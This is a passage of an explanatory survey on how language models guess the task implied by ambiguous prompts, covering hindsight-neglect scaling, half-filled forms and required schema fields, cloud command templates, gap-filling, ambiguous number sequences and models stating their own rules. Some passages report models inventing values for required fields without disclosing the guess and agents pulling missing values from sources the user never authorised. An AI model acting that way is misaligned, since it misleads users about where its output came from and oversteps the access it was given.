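This prompt is less ambiguous than the hawk prompt because the words "right decision" favour the expected-value rule. The people who checked a sample of the questions for McKenzie and colleagues agreed with the intended answer every time.

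Small models scored about 50%. Accuracy fell below chance once training used more than roughly 10²² arithmetic operations, and it fell most steeply for models from DeepMind and Anthropic. McKenzie and colleagues explain that small models could follow neither rule, while larger ones could pick up the good-outcome rule and so were consistently wrong. They connect this with goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues a goal that fits its examples but isn't the intended one.

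The decline didn't continue. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the task on four sizes of Google's PaLM:

| Weights | Accuracy on hindsight neglect |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 46.7% |
| 8 billion | 20.0% |
| 62 billion | 44.8% |
| 540 billion | 88.3% |

*Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (2022) suggests that the hindsight neglect task contains an easier "distractor task", which is to judge a decision by its outcome. Medium-sized models can do only the distractor, while large ones can ignore it and do the real task. The paper calls this hypothesis speculative and doesn't test it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) later showed that GPT-4 reversed the trend of larger models doing worse on hindsight neglect, and argued from this that some abilities are hard to predict from smaller models.

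Another winning task shows that models can follow a distractor task even when the prompt states the intended one. The prompt asked models to round a number to a given number of significant figures by choosing between two options. For 93786.33378597 and two significant figures, the options were 94000 and 93786.33, which is rounded to two decimal places. Small models guessed at random. Most of the larger ones scored well below chance because they consistently rounded to decimal places. Accuracy recovered in the largest PaLM models here too.

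Strong models now do well on the hindsight neglect task. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 on it with different amounts of reasoning. Most scored close to 100%, and the amount of reasoning made little difference. The questions had been public for more than two years, so they may have been in the models' training data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the task as an example of inverse scaling, but its curves are from 2023 and describe models that have long been superseded.

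Accurate but unrepresentative examples can still mislead newer models. Gema and colleagues also asked models to predict students' grades from their habits, using data they built so that students who studied more had higher grades overall but lower grades within each group. The typical error was 0.2 to 0.25 grade points when the examples came from the new student's group, and 1.2 to 1.5 when they came from another group.

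Reasoning for up to 20,000 tokens didn't reduce the error, because it couldn't supply the missing information about the new student's group. A warning that the examples might not apply would have helped the reader more than further reasoning. But Gema and colleagues' sample prompt for their main version of the task includes the instruction to give the answer and "say nothing else".

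## Command templates and half-filled forms

A prompt can imply a task without containing a single demonstration. Suppose someone sends a model this form with no instruction:

```
Name: Ana Ruiz
Date of birth:
Reason for visit:
```

The blanks suggest that something is missing, but not where the model should get it. At least four tasks fit:

| Possible task | Output |
|---|---|
| Invent sample data | Born 12 June 1985, annual check-up |
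| Extract the values from an email above the form | Born 4 March 1988, sore knee |
| Ask the user | "What is Ana's date of birth, and why is she coming in?" |
| Return a clean template | All three fields blank, including the name |

If the model responds with a question or an empty template, the user can see immediately how it interpreted the form. Invented and extracted values look alike, so someone who hasn't read the email can't tell a made-up birthday from a real one. A made-up birthday is harmless in a test database, but in a medical record it is an error that nobody has a reason to look for. The heading "Sample data" above the invented values would be enough to disclose the guess.

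### A server region copied from two examples

A command template combines blanks with demonstrations. Besides AmbiBench's classification tasks, Tamkin and colleagues tried one such template in 2022, in which an employee wants commands that create storage "buckets" on Amazon's cloud service. In shortened form, the prompt ran:

```
Bucket for Sato Tamotsu: s3://bucket-for-sato --region ap-northeast-1
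Bucket for Yuki Hashimoto: s3://bucket-for-yuki --region ap-northeast-1
Bucket for Margaret Richards:
```

The code "ap-northeast-1" stands for servers in Japan. Every bucket may belong there, or each bucket may belong near its user, with the name as a clue to where that user lives. The two completed commands fit either reading, and the instruction above them didn't mention regions.

OpenAI's text-davinci-002 sometimes kept the Japanese region and sometimes switched, and the choice varied with the national origin of the name. White American names led to other regions, mostly in the United States and Europe, far more often than Indian or Greek names did. The experiment doesn't show why. The model may have inferred where the person lived, or American regions may be common in the code it learned from.

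With one more example in the prompt, showing a bucket in Japan for someone with, say, a Greek name, the model was almost always right about other Greek names. Like the Lima line in the Nairobi prompt, this example distinguishes between the two readings, which a third Japanese name would not do. Tamkin and colleagues report the improvement only for names of the same origin as the added example, so a Greek name might not have corrected the error for an American one.

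A command with the wrong region is still valid and runs without an error message. Tamkin and colleagues warn that the mistake would be hard to spot in a long command with many arguments. They sorted the outputs into commands with the Japanese region, commands with another region, and invalid commands, which leaves no category for outputs that ask which region to use.

### Five levels of instruction for a blank

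Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026), in *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, studied blanks in running text. They removed one to three sentences from news articles, Wikipedia entries and short stories to create 9,142 problems. They then had 20 open models with up to 70 billion parameters fill the gaps. GPT-4.1-mini graded the answers from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as fluency and faithfulness to the context. The researchers also used automatic metrics to compare the answers with the original sentences.

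| Level | What the prompt added to the passage | Mean grade | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 3.70 | 0.298 |
| 1 | An instruction to guess a given number of sentences | 3.76 | 0.345 |
| 2 | The position of the gap as well | 3.80 | 0.348 |
| 3 | The same details as a list | 3.78 | 0.344 |
| 4 | The list and two worked examples | 3.64 | 0.295 |

The Level 0 prompts included a system message, a standing instruction placed before the user's text, that told the model to fill in the blank. The result therefore shows that models get nearly the same grade with a very short instruction as with a detailed one. It doesn't show whether a model given only the blank would guess the task, proofread the passage, or ask what to do with it.

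Between levels 0 and 2, the similarity scores rose by about 17%, more than the grades did. Some of that gain may have come from two practical details included in the prompt from level 1 onwards: the number of missing sentences and an instruction to mark the answer with tags.

Even "fill in the blank" leaves a choice between returning the missing words and returning the whole completed text. The models did both, and many added an introduction or an explanation. Hossain and colleagues wrote rules to extract the answer and discard the rest. If a model had explained how it understood the task, those rules would probably have removed the explanation before grading.

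The drop at level 4 may itself come from a wrongly guessed task. Hossain and colleagues suggest that the worked examples drew attention away from the story, but the examples were also poor demonstrations of the task. They filled a gap in "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog" with one or two words, while the prompt asked for whole sentences but also told models to follow the examples. A model that followed them closely would answer too briefly. Llama-3.3-70B's similarity score fell from 0.371 to 0.258 between levels 3 and 4, which fits this explanation, although Hossain and colleagues don't report answer lengths.

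Larger models did not always give better answers. Gemma-2-2B earned the highest mean grade, 4.02, at level 1, while Llama-3.3-70B never averaged above 3.71. Telling the ten largest models to reason step by step raised their grades by less than 1%.

Answers could also get high grades without being true. In a passage about Chester, Arkansas, the missing sentence put the share of households with one person at 14.3% and the share with someone aged 65 or over living alone at 2.9%. A model wrote 28.6% and 11.4%, and GPT-4.1-mini gave this answer 5 out of 5 on every quality, including faithfulness to the context. The grader was given the passage and the answer but not the original sentence, so the scoring rewarded the task "write something that fits". A person filling in a half-empty record would usually want the actual figures, or a note that they are missing.

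### Choosing between descriptions of the task

One way to find out which task a model has guessed is to have it choose among task descriptions. Yang, Deen and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Interpretation Risk*, did this for messages that one model sends to another. In their example, the task in "Who designed this building?" is to name a person. A model that replies "an architect" has done a different task, whereas naming the wrong person would be a mistake within the right task.

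The probe shows the receiving model a message and three options: the intended task, a closely related task about the same record, and "None of these/unclear". The related task is to give the entity's category if the question is about an entity, or to name the attribute if the question asks for a value. Yang and colleagues repeated the probe six times for each message and model, changing the wording and the order of the options. In a separate call, the model answered the original question. They tested five open models of 20 to 35 billion parameters on 6,629 questions.

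The share of wrong choices, counting "None of these" as wrong, ranged from 1.7% for Qwen3.6 to 10.7% for Nemotron-3 Nano. Much of that gap came from the order in which the probe listed the tasks. Nemotron chose wrongly 24.5% of the time when the intended task was last, but only 3.1% when it was first and 4.5% when it was second. Without the probes that listed the intended task last, the range was 1.5% to 5.5%, and Mistral Small had the highest rate.

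The most effective fix was to state what kind of answer the user wanted. On 1,579 questions, a system that rewrote risky messages reduced wrong choices from 4.16% to 2.31%. In 97% of the messages it changed, it kept the question and added a line about the output, such as an instruction to give the name of the thing asked for. On a form, a similar line would be "Use only values from the email".

A model's choice in the probe is only a rough guide to what it does when it answers. Yang and colleagues had another model judge which task each answer performed, for four models and 1,658 questions. On average, models chose wrongly in the probe 12.7% of the time for messages where the answer performed the related task, and 3.4% where it performed the intended one. The probe distinguished the two kinds of answer only moderately well (0.63, where 0.5 is chance). In a stricter test, models had to select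 an operation on a table, such as returning a field's value or its name. Assuming they would always do the intended task predicted their actions better than the probe did.

These messages were ordinary questions that mostly made the task clear, so the low error rates don't apply to a form without instructions. The probe also includes the correct description among its options, which makes it easier than articulation, and it doesn't measure disclosure.

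### Fields that demand a value

Software often has a model fill in a schema, a fixed list of fields with rules about what each may contain. A schema can make a field compulsory even when the input has nothing to put in it. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, gave 13 models a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies but none of the replies' text, and asked about the public reaction. Any specific answer had to be an invention. The question stayed the same while the answer format changed:

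| Model | Invented, in prose | Invented, fields that allow "insufficient evidence" | Invented, required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open models | 65% to 100% | 60% to 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 could evidently recognise that the replies were missing, since it almost always said so when answering in prose. When it had to fill in required fields, it reported that opinion was "mixed" and listed themes. Haiku avoided inventing content by breaking the format. In all 40 trials, it explained in prose why it couldn't fill in the fields. A person would read that as disclosure, but a program that expects a schema would treat it as a failure.

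When a field is required, a model must invent something or break the rules, and a person facing a compulsory drop-down menu might also pick any option. The middle column is stronger evidence of a bad guess because an honest answer was available. GPT-5.5 always gave that answer, but the open models, which had at most 26 billion weights, mostly did not. Usman also ran five of the open models with software that blocked any output outside the schema. These five still never chose "insufficient evidence" or left the field empty for sentiment, themes or a typical reaction, although two of them sometimes did so in a less important field. They seem to have treated the schema as an instruction to supply an answer.

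Telling models not to infer sentiment worked much better when they answered in prose than when they filled in a schema. In prose, the instruction reduced invention from 39% to 4%. With required fields, it made no difference for four of the six models tested, though Usman ran only ten trials per model.

The type of field also matters. In another test, the input was a support ticket for a phone call that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 filled in the customer's mood in all 20 trials, for example as "frustrated" because the ticket was urgent and the customer had called before. It never made up a customer quote, and wrote in that field that none was available. (Usman's abstract describes the model quoting customers it never heard, which these counts contradict.) The model could explain a gap in a text field but not in a menu of moods, so readers of a completed form can see that the quote is missing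 without learning that the mood is a guess. Opus returned its own small schema, with a status of "insufficient data" and a reason, which a program could read.

Some developers ask for invented values. The prompt in *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extracting data from images, tells models that can't find a required value to enter a hash sign in a text field or choose the first permitted option in a menu. A hash sign is obviously a placeholder, but if the menu for "Reason for visit" starts with "Check-up", the default looks like a real answer.

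A correctly structured form is also weak evidence that its contents are right. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found that 17% to 31% of values were wrong even for models whose output matched the schema more than 97% of the time. Those figures cover every kind of wrong value, including misreadings.

### Systems that show their suggestions

A form-filling system can let the user check a guess before it takes effect. Aveni, Fox and Hartmann (2023) built *OmniFill*, a browser extension that uses GPT-3.5 to infer the task from text the user has selected, recent searches, the current state of the form and earlier completed forms. It puts a purple outline around each field it has a suggestion for, and the user accepts or ignores the suggestion.

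When the user had already filled in part of a form, the model sometimes only repeated those entries without filling in the rest, as if its task were to confirm them. Aveni and colleagues therefore sent a second request that hid the user's entries. In one task, 9% of the completions included at least one suggestion that only this second request had produced.

OmniFill rarely suggested a value that it couldn't find in the material it had collected. Its prompt let the model answer "false" for any field that needed no change. When the developers added a sentence requiring a useful suggestion for every field, even an uncertain one, the model filled in all of them.

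In one exercise of an 18-person study, participants put phone numbers and T-shirt sizes into a standard format. The model received their saved corrections but not the written instructions, and it often needed many examples before its suggestions became reliable. A purple outline marked the value the system proposed, but didn't show which rule it had inferred or where the value came from. Participants wanted to see more of the context behind the suggestions.

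Newer systems fill in and submit web forms themselves. *Fara-1.5* (2026) gives an example in which the user supplied ratings for a colleague but no answer to a required question about how she could improve. The agent asked the user for the answer, entered it word for word and submitted the form. But *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that other agents tend to look for a missing value in sources the user never authorised instead of leaving the field blank.

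The usual form-filling benchmarks can't show how common either behaviour is. *FormGym* (2025) gives the agent a profile that contains the answers, and *FormFactory* (2025) scores clicks and completed forms. Usman's tests come closer, but they count invented values and refusals and don't record whether a model says what it took the form to be for. Researchers have measured disclosure for database requests, but no one appears to have measured it for forms. A test could give models Ana Ruiz's form with and without the email and count how often they say where the values came from. It would also need forms headed "Sample data for testing", to check whether models ask about a choice the heading already settles.

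## Number sequences with more than one continuation

The sequence 7, 11, 15 can continue in more than one way. The obvious rule is to add 4, which gives 19. *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2023) gives a second rule, under which the next number is 15 again.

The first rule is 4x + 3, which gives 7, 11 and 15 for x = 1, 2 and 3, and then 19 for x = 4. The second is 3x OR 3, written `(3 * x) | 3` in the programming language Python. OR compares two numbers in binary and puts a 1 wherever either of them has a 1. Since 3 is 11 in binary, the rule turns the last two binary digits of 3x into 1s. Starting from x = 2:

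| x | 3x | 3x in binary | After OR with 11 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 110 | 111 | 7 |
| 3 | 9 | 1001 | 1011 | 11 |
| 4 | 12 | 1100 | 1111 | 15 |
| 5 | 15 | 1111 | 1111 | 15 |

A longer sequence doesn't always help. Both rules also fit 3, 7, 11, 15, the first starting from x = 0 and the second from x = 1. If any formula is allowed, every sequence has more than one continuation. For example, 4x + 3 + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) also begins 7, 11, 15 but continues with 25.

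Bartsch and colleagues therefore fixed the set of rules. They took eight function templates, such as ax + b and ax OR b, filled in constants from 0 to 4, and got 197 functions. They then used a program to search for pairs of functions that agree for a few terms before differing. The prompt listed the templates and warned that a sequence might not start at x = 0, so a model had enough information to notice the ambiguity. The paper reports 57 ambiguous sequences in one place and 140 ambiguous four-number sequences in another, so the size of the test is unclear.

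### Asking for the number and the rule separately

Each model received two prompts about the same sequence, one asking for the next number and the other for a Python function that generates the sequence. Neither prompt included the model's answer to the other. Cross-context consistency is the share of cases in which the function produces both the original sequence and the next number that the model gave. For 7, 11, 15, the answers "19" and "4x + 3" are consistent, and so are "15" and "3x OR 3", but "19" and "3x OR 3" are not.

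| Model | Correct next number, one possible answer | Correct rule, one possible answer | Consistency, ambiguous sequences | Expected from independent choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 66% | 31% | 67% | 8.5% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 78% | 50% | 75% | 10% |
| gpt-4 | 79% | 59% | 82% | 15% |

Consistency can be higher than accuracy on rules because a rule counted as accurate only if it was the exact function that generated the sequence, while any function that produced the right numbers could count as consistent.

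The last column gives a baseline that is easy to beat, because it assumes that a model picks at random among the valid answers each time, after allowing for its error rate. A model with a strong preference for adding a constant would answer "19" to one prompt and "4x + 3" to the other even if the two answers had no connection. In the hidden-task formula, this preference is a high prior for one task, and the experimenters always took the model's most likely output. The results are therefore good evidence that the guess is stable, but weaker evidence that a model can report which rule led it to write 19.

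Bartsch and colleagues varied the instructions, telling the models to choose randomly if several answers fitted, to give the most likely answer, or to make the number and the rule match. The share of self-consistent answers hardly changed. A model that chose at random between the two rules for 7, 11, 15 would have given self-consistent answers only about half the time.

When GPT-4 was inconsistent, it had usually failed to find a working rule. In one follow-up test with four-number sequences, it gave a correct rule 72% of the time, and a rule that was both correct and consistent with its continuation 70% of the time. It switched rules more often when the numbers were in binary, which made the task harder. For two-number binary sequences, those figures fell to 34% and 19%.

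The models assessed their own consistency poorly. Bartsch and colleagues showed each model its rule and the sequence with its continuation, and asked whether the two were consistent. The two weaker models answered yes too often. GPT-4, the most consistent of the three, answered no so often that it greatly underestimated its own consistency. Some of these errors may be failures of arithmetic. To check 7, 11, 15, 15 against 3x OR 3, a model has to infer that x starts at 2 and carry out four binary operations before writing anything. Whatever the cause, a user could not have relied on these models to tell whether their stated rule matched their answer.

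### Alternatives that the answer leaves out

A model that always answers 19 may still have computed that 15 is possible. Bartsch and colleagues looked for such hidden alternatives by comparing the probabilities that text-davinci-003 gave to different answers. A sequence passes their test if every correct continuation is more probable than every incorrect one. Suppose the model gives 19 a probability of 0.90, 15 a probability of 0.05 and 23 a probability of 0.01. The sequence passes because 15 and 19 both rank above 23, but it would fail if 15 and 23 swapped probabilities.

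text-davinci-003 passed almost every time on continuations, but the best pass rate on rules, which the experimenters presented as multiple-choice options, was 30%. So the model could rank the other number highly without ranking the other rule highly. After 7, 11, 15, for example, a model might favour a second 15 simply because 15 is already in the sequence. Bartsch and colleagues also say they can't rule out an effect from how often a sequence appeared in the training text.

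They conclude that models usually place "significant weight" on alternative answers, but the test only compares ranks. They report a median log probability of about −13.8 for correct answers that the model did not choose and −20.7 for incorrect ones. OpenAI's interface gave natural logarithms, so the probabilities are about one in a million and one in a billion. The first is about a thousand times the second, but an answer with a one-in-a-million chance would almost never appear, even if the model drew answers at random according to their probabilities.

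A model can therefore make the same guess in two separate prompts, rank another valid answer above all the wrong ones, and still show the user only one number. The experiment could not have measured whether the model would disclose the other answer, because the prompt asked for "the next number and only the next number".

In another prompt, Bartsch and colleagues asked the models to list all the possible answers, up to five. They scored the lists on precision (the share of listed answers that were correct) and recall (the share of correct answers that were listed). Precision was generally high, but recall peaked at 41% for continuations and 49% for rules. Listing just one of two valid continuations gives 50% recall, so these models found few alternatives. Recall rose as the prompt included more worked examples. More capable models were not clearly better, and text-davinci-003 had the highest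 recall for rules.

These results are for models from 2023 that were given the possible functions. An ordinary prompt includes no such list, which should make alternatives harder to find. But newer reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, are much better at listing alternatives. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested models on puzzles for which a program could list every valid solution. One puzzle showed which squares of a grid held blocks when viewed from above, and the model had to propose ways the blocks could be stacked. When there were 27 valid stackings, GPT-5 found 98.8% of them and GPT-4o, which doesn't reason first, found 14.3%.

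When there were 125 valid stackings, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 proposed only valid ones, but they repeated themselves and found only 65% to 79% of the possibilities. These models would probably find both continuations of 7, 11, 15 if asked for them, but they might still miss unusual rules. In a puzzle about logical formulas, none of the seven models found any valid formulas with more than three operators until Chen and colleagues asked for formulas of a specific length.

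### Committing to one rule

A model that can list alternatives doesn't necessarily consider them unprompted. Psychologists study this in people with the "number game", in which a participant sees a few numbers from an unknown source and judges whether another number is likely to belong with them. In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a case with the numbers 15, 39 and 35. Only 18% of participants thought 41 was likely to come next. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 each answered yes in all ten runs, on the grounds that all the numbers were odd.

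From that explanation, the reader learns which rule the model guessed, but not that other rules also fit, such as "numbers between 10 and 40". Wu and colleagues picked this case as an example of strong disagreement between models and people, so it is not typical, and only 11 people answered the question.

Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, compared people with OpenAI's o1-mini on 255 sets of numbers and tested how well several statistical models predicted their answers. People's answers best matched a model that averages over many possible rules, as the hidden-task formula does. The answers of o1-mini best matched a model that picks the rule under which the examples are most probable, regardless of how plausible that rule was to begin with.

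This explains why, after seeing only the number 10, o1-mini mostly accepted only 10, while people also accepted some nearby numbers and some multiples of 5. The rule that makes 10 most probable is "always 10". This description of o1-mini's behaviour is rough, because even the best statistical model fit it loosely (a divergence of 0.42, where 0 is a perfect match). With four examples, o1-mini followed the averaging model about as closely as people did.

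### Sequences with no rule

Models also state rules for sequences that have none. Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025), in *The Idola Tribus of AI*, asked five models to explain "the regularity" in series of five numbers, including 100 random series such as 2, 33, 9, 25, 51. On average, the models identified random series as random only 12.8% of the time. When the prompt explicitly allowed that answer, the average rose to 75.8%, although Gemini 2.5 Flash rose only from 17% to 30%.

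OpenAI's o3 often stated rules that were wrong. It called 28 of the 100 series random and gave a rule for the other 72, but when it later judged those rules, it accepted only 24. When told it could answer "random", it did so for 87 series. A request to explain "the regularity" implies that there is one, so o3 may have taken its task to be producing a rule whether or not one existed, much as models filled in required fields on a form.

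Explicitly allowing models to answer "no formula found" also helped in a test by Ganeshan (2026), in *Where Induction Runs Out*. The test gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 the first 20 terms of sequences from a public encyclopedia. When a sequence had no simple recurrence (a formula that computes each term from earlier ones), Claude gave this answer 65% of the time, Llama 89% and GPT-4o 95%.

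Confident mistakes were more common on sequences that had a recurrence. GPT-4o continued 45% of these sequences wrongly while rating its confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, compared with 5% of the sequences without one. Claude and Llama also made more confident mistakes when there was a recurrence. Each figure comes from only 17 to 20 sequences, so the exact percentages mean little, but a model's confidence was clearly a poor guide to whether it had found the right rule.

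Ganeshan also describes "deceptive prefixes", where a simple but wrong rule fits the start of a sequence. If the block 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 repeats, the rule "alternate 0 and 1" fits the first seven terms and fails at the eighth. In a sample of 20,000 sequences from the encyclopedia, 1,698 fitted a recurrence at first but fitted none once at least 40 terms were available. A model shown only the first few terms of such a sequence may give a neat rule that later terms would refute.

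### Testing rival rules

A model that can ask for more evidence can revise its first guess. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models three numbers that fitted four rules, one of which was the hidden rule. For example, 79, 43, 31 fits "all prime", "at least one prime", "all positive" and "in descending order". On each of up to 45 turns, the model stated its current guess, proposed three new numbers and learned whether they fitted the hidden rule.

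Models tended to test numbers that fitted their own guess. If the guess is "all prime" and the hidden rule is "all positive", any three primes will get a yes, and the model will learn nothing. Testing 4, 6, 8, which doesn't fit the guess, would expose the mistake. Turning on reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33% to 41%, but the model ran fewer tests that didn't fit its guess, down from 0.50 to 0.14 for each test that did. The two smaller Qwen3 models changed in the same way, so reasoning improved the models' guesses without making them test rival rules more often.

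Prompts that encouraged such checks raised the average success rate of six reasoning models from 42% to 56%. One prompt told the model to pick a property of its last three numbers and try the opposite. Testing numbers that fit a guess can also be informative if the hidden rule is narrower than the guess, but most of the hidden rules here were broad.

The writer of a sequence puzzle can also remove the ambiguity in advance. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) requires test items to be "unquestionable", meaning that no rule about as simple as the intended one gives a different continuation. The series a, b, b, c, c fails this requirement because "write the nth letter n times" continues it with c, while "write a once and every later letter twice" continues it with d.

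Hernández-Orallo measures a rule's simplicity by the probability that a language model gives to a written description of it. The procedure shows more terms of a sequence until no rival rule of similar simplicity remains. With Qwen3-14B as the measuring model, 71 of 107 sequences passed. The sequence 7, 11, 15 might also pass, since "add 4 each time" is a far more ordinary description than one involving binary digits. A sequence that passes may still have more than one reasonable continuation, because another model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, generated the rivals and could have missed some.

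## Asking a model to state the rule it follows

The most direct way to find out which task a model has guessed is to ask it. When Bartsch and colleagues did this for number sequences, the rule GPT-4 stated usually matched its continuation. Stated rules were less reliable for tasks involving words. In AmbiBench's small test, text-davinci-002 labelled sentences well but often named the wrong category.

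### Writing the missing instruction

In *Instruction Induction*, Honovich, Shaham and colleagues (2023) asked models to infer an instruction from examples of it being followed. The model read that a friend had received an instruction and five inputs, and had written an output for each. The five pairs followed, and the prompt ended with "The instruction was" for the model to complete. When the outputs were formal versions of the inputs, such as "At your earliest convenience" for "As soon as you can", a good completion was "translate the inputs into more formal language". The 24 tasks ranged from forming plurals to judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

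The same instruction can be worded correctly in many ways, so the researchers scored each generated instruction by whether it worked. They gave the instruction to the largest InstructGPT model (text-davinci-002) without any demonstrations and compared the model's outputs for 100 new inputs with the correct outputs. They call this score execution accuracy.

| Writer of the instruction | Execution accuracy |
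|---|---|
| People | 66.4 |
| InstructGPT, largest | 43.6 |
| InstructGPT, second largest | 8.8 |
| GPT-3, largest | 6.5 |

The people did better than 66.4 suggests, because InstructGPT couldn't always follow a correct description. For all but one task, at least four out of five of them described the task correctly. Newer models also have trouble following correct descriptions. In its 2026 experiments, *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive, and told it to scan from left to right until it found a counterexample. The instruction helped with short and medium sequences, but accuracy still collapsed on long ones.

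Execution accuracy measures whether an instruction describes the intended task, not whether it is faithful to the model's own answers. Honovich and colleagues give an example where these could differ. If the input is "The coffee is too hot" and the output is "The, too, hot", the task could be to list the words containing a T or to list the three-letter words. If a model followed the three-letter rule and stated it, its instruction would be faithful but would score badly if the intended rule was about the letter T. Five demonstrations were usually enough to resolve such ambiguity in their tasks.

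### Simple text rules and altered inputs

To check whether a stated rule is faithful, an experimenter needs to know which rule the model's answers follow. Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, built the ArticulateRules dataset for this purpose. They had finished most of the work by June 2023, so they tested only GPT-3 and GPT-4.

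Each input is a string of five lower-case words or numbers, labelled True or False by a simple rule, such as "contains the word 'lizard'". There are 29 kinds of rule. Given labelled examples, a model has to label a new input, choose between two descriptions of the rule, or write its own description.

Labelling ordinary inputs correctly doesn't show which rule a model is using. If the intended rule is "contains the word 'paris'", a model that looks for those five letters anywhere will make hardly any mistakes. The dataset therefore includes 15 kinds of alteration that make rival rules give different labels. In these three examples, the intended rule labels the altered input False, while the rival rule labels it True:

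| Intended rule | Ordinary input | Altered input | Rival rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the word "paris" | song rome rain snow paris | song rome rain snow parisian | Contains the letters "paris" |
| The first word is "bush" | bush field lion river ring | shrub field lion river ring | Starts with any word for a bush |
| Contains the word "receive" | star receive lamp rose silk | star recieve lamp rose silk | Contains "receive", even misspelt |

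The model needs altered inputs as well, because ordinary examples leave the rule ambiguous. Half of the examples in each prompt were therefore altered, but never in the same way as the final input. Even so, no finite test can exclude every rival rule. A model might be following the rule "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", and nobody would notice until an input contained the made-up word.

Sherburn and colleagues then took the three rules that each model classified best and tested whether it could state them:

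| Model | Labels, ordinary inputs | Labels, altered inputs | Choosing a description | Writing a description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 93% | 100% | 72% |
| GPT-3 davinci (largest) | 99% | 90% | 45% | 7% |
| GPT-3 curie | 94% | 76% | 44% | 1% |
| GPT-3 babbage | 92% | 73% | 51% | 0% |
| GPT-3 ada (smallest) | 96% | 82% | 51% | 0% |

Chance is 50% in every column except the last, where it is zero. So davinci labelled nearly as well as GPT-4 but could not pick the right description from two. Each percentage in the last column covers 96 attempts, 32 for each of three rules, and curie's 1% is a single correct description. GPT-4's 72% applies only to its best three of the 29 rules, and the best three may have differed between models.

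A correct description of the rule doesn't prove that the model used that rule to choose its labels. The examples are still in the prompt, so GPT-4 could have worked out the rule from them when asked to state it.

### Fine-tuning GPT-3 to state its rules

Sherburn and colleagues also tried to teach davinci this ability. They first trained it to label ordinary inputs, kept the ten rules on which it made no errors, and then trained it on altered inputs. The resulting model labelled more than 90% of both kinds of input correctly for all ten rules. When asked to write the rule, it failed in all 200 cases.

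Next they trained it on 500 correct descriptions, always leaving out the rule they would test. It still scored 0% on seven of the ten rules and above 15% on only one. More varied wording, worked reasoning and different training settings didn't help much. But in the multiple-choice test, training raised the number of rules with above-chance scores from six to nine. Since the descriptions covered so few rules, the experiment doesn't show that a broader set would fail too.

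It's also uncertain whether the model had learned the ten rules. When the researchers left Markdown formatting out of the alterations used in training, the model scored above 90% on Markdown-formatted inputs for only three rules. For the other seven, it may have learned something that matched the rule only on the kinds of input used in training. If so, "contains the word 'lizard'" would not have been a fully faithful statement of what it had learned, even though the test would have marked it correct.

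### Logical rules in models and people

*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) uses a task from psychology in which a hidden rule determines whether an object is "wudsy". The model reads descriptions such as "medium blue rectangle" in sets of one to five, labels each object and then sees the correct labels. Of the 112 rules, 34 combine features using words like "and", "or" and "not". The other 78 also depend on the rest of the set, as in "same color as another object".

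The researchers first had GPT-4 label the objects without explanation. In a second experiment, it had to state its rule before labelling each set. The accuracy figures below are for the last quarter of each list:

| Measure | Feature rules | Rules about the set |
|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy | 93.2% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4's accuracy, labels only | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| GPT-4's accuracy after stating a rule | 93.4% | 68.7% |
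| Labels that agree with GPT-4's stated rule | 96.3% | 95.5% |
| Final stated rules equivalent to the true rule | 44.1% | 0% |

GPT-4 stated its rule before it wrote the labels, so it could have applied what it had just written. This would explain the high agreement between rules and labels, which Loo and colleagues take as a sign that both come from a common representation. Bartsch's test was stricter because it used separate prompts. GPT-4's accuracy was also about five points lower when it had to state a rule, which suggests that the labels it gave without stating a rule drew on something the stated rules left out.

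The stated rules were often long lists of features. When the correct rule was "same color as another object", GPT-4's final rule covered large circles, medium triangles and small circles that weren't green. That rule fitted only 39% of the labels GPT-4 had seen. A statistical learner with logical concepts built in found 82.4% of the feature rules, so the examples contained enough information to identify most of them.

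There is no human figure to compare with GPT-4's 44.1%. The psychologists who designed the task also asked their participants for rules, but did not analyse the descriptions, which were much vaguer than the rules people seemed to be applying. People, like language models, can do a task without being able to describe it precisely.

### Tests on models of 2026

Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *HERO'S JOURNEY*, scored acting on a rule and stating it separately. In their text game, a player reads accounts of earlier warriors and must work out which weapon defeats a new guardian. The accounts always contain enough information to recover the rule. Three of the eight rule types show how differently the two scores can behave:

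- Two-part: the guardian's class determines the weapon's size, and its role determines the color.
- Exception: class determines the size, except that one role always requires the same weapon.
- Conditional: class determines whether the role controls size or color.

For a player who succeeds on attempt t out of n possible options, the efficiency score is (n/t − 1)/(n − 1). This gives 1 for success on the first attempt and 0 for success on the last. With four options, the possible scores are 1, 1/3, 1/9 and 0, so trying the options in random order would average 0.36. The table gives this baseline for each rule, followed by each player's scores for acting and stating:

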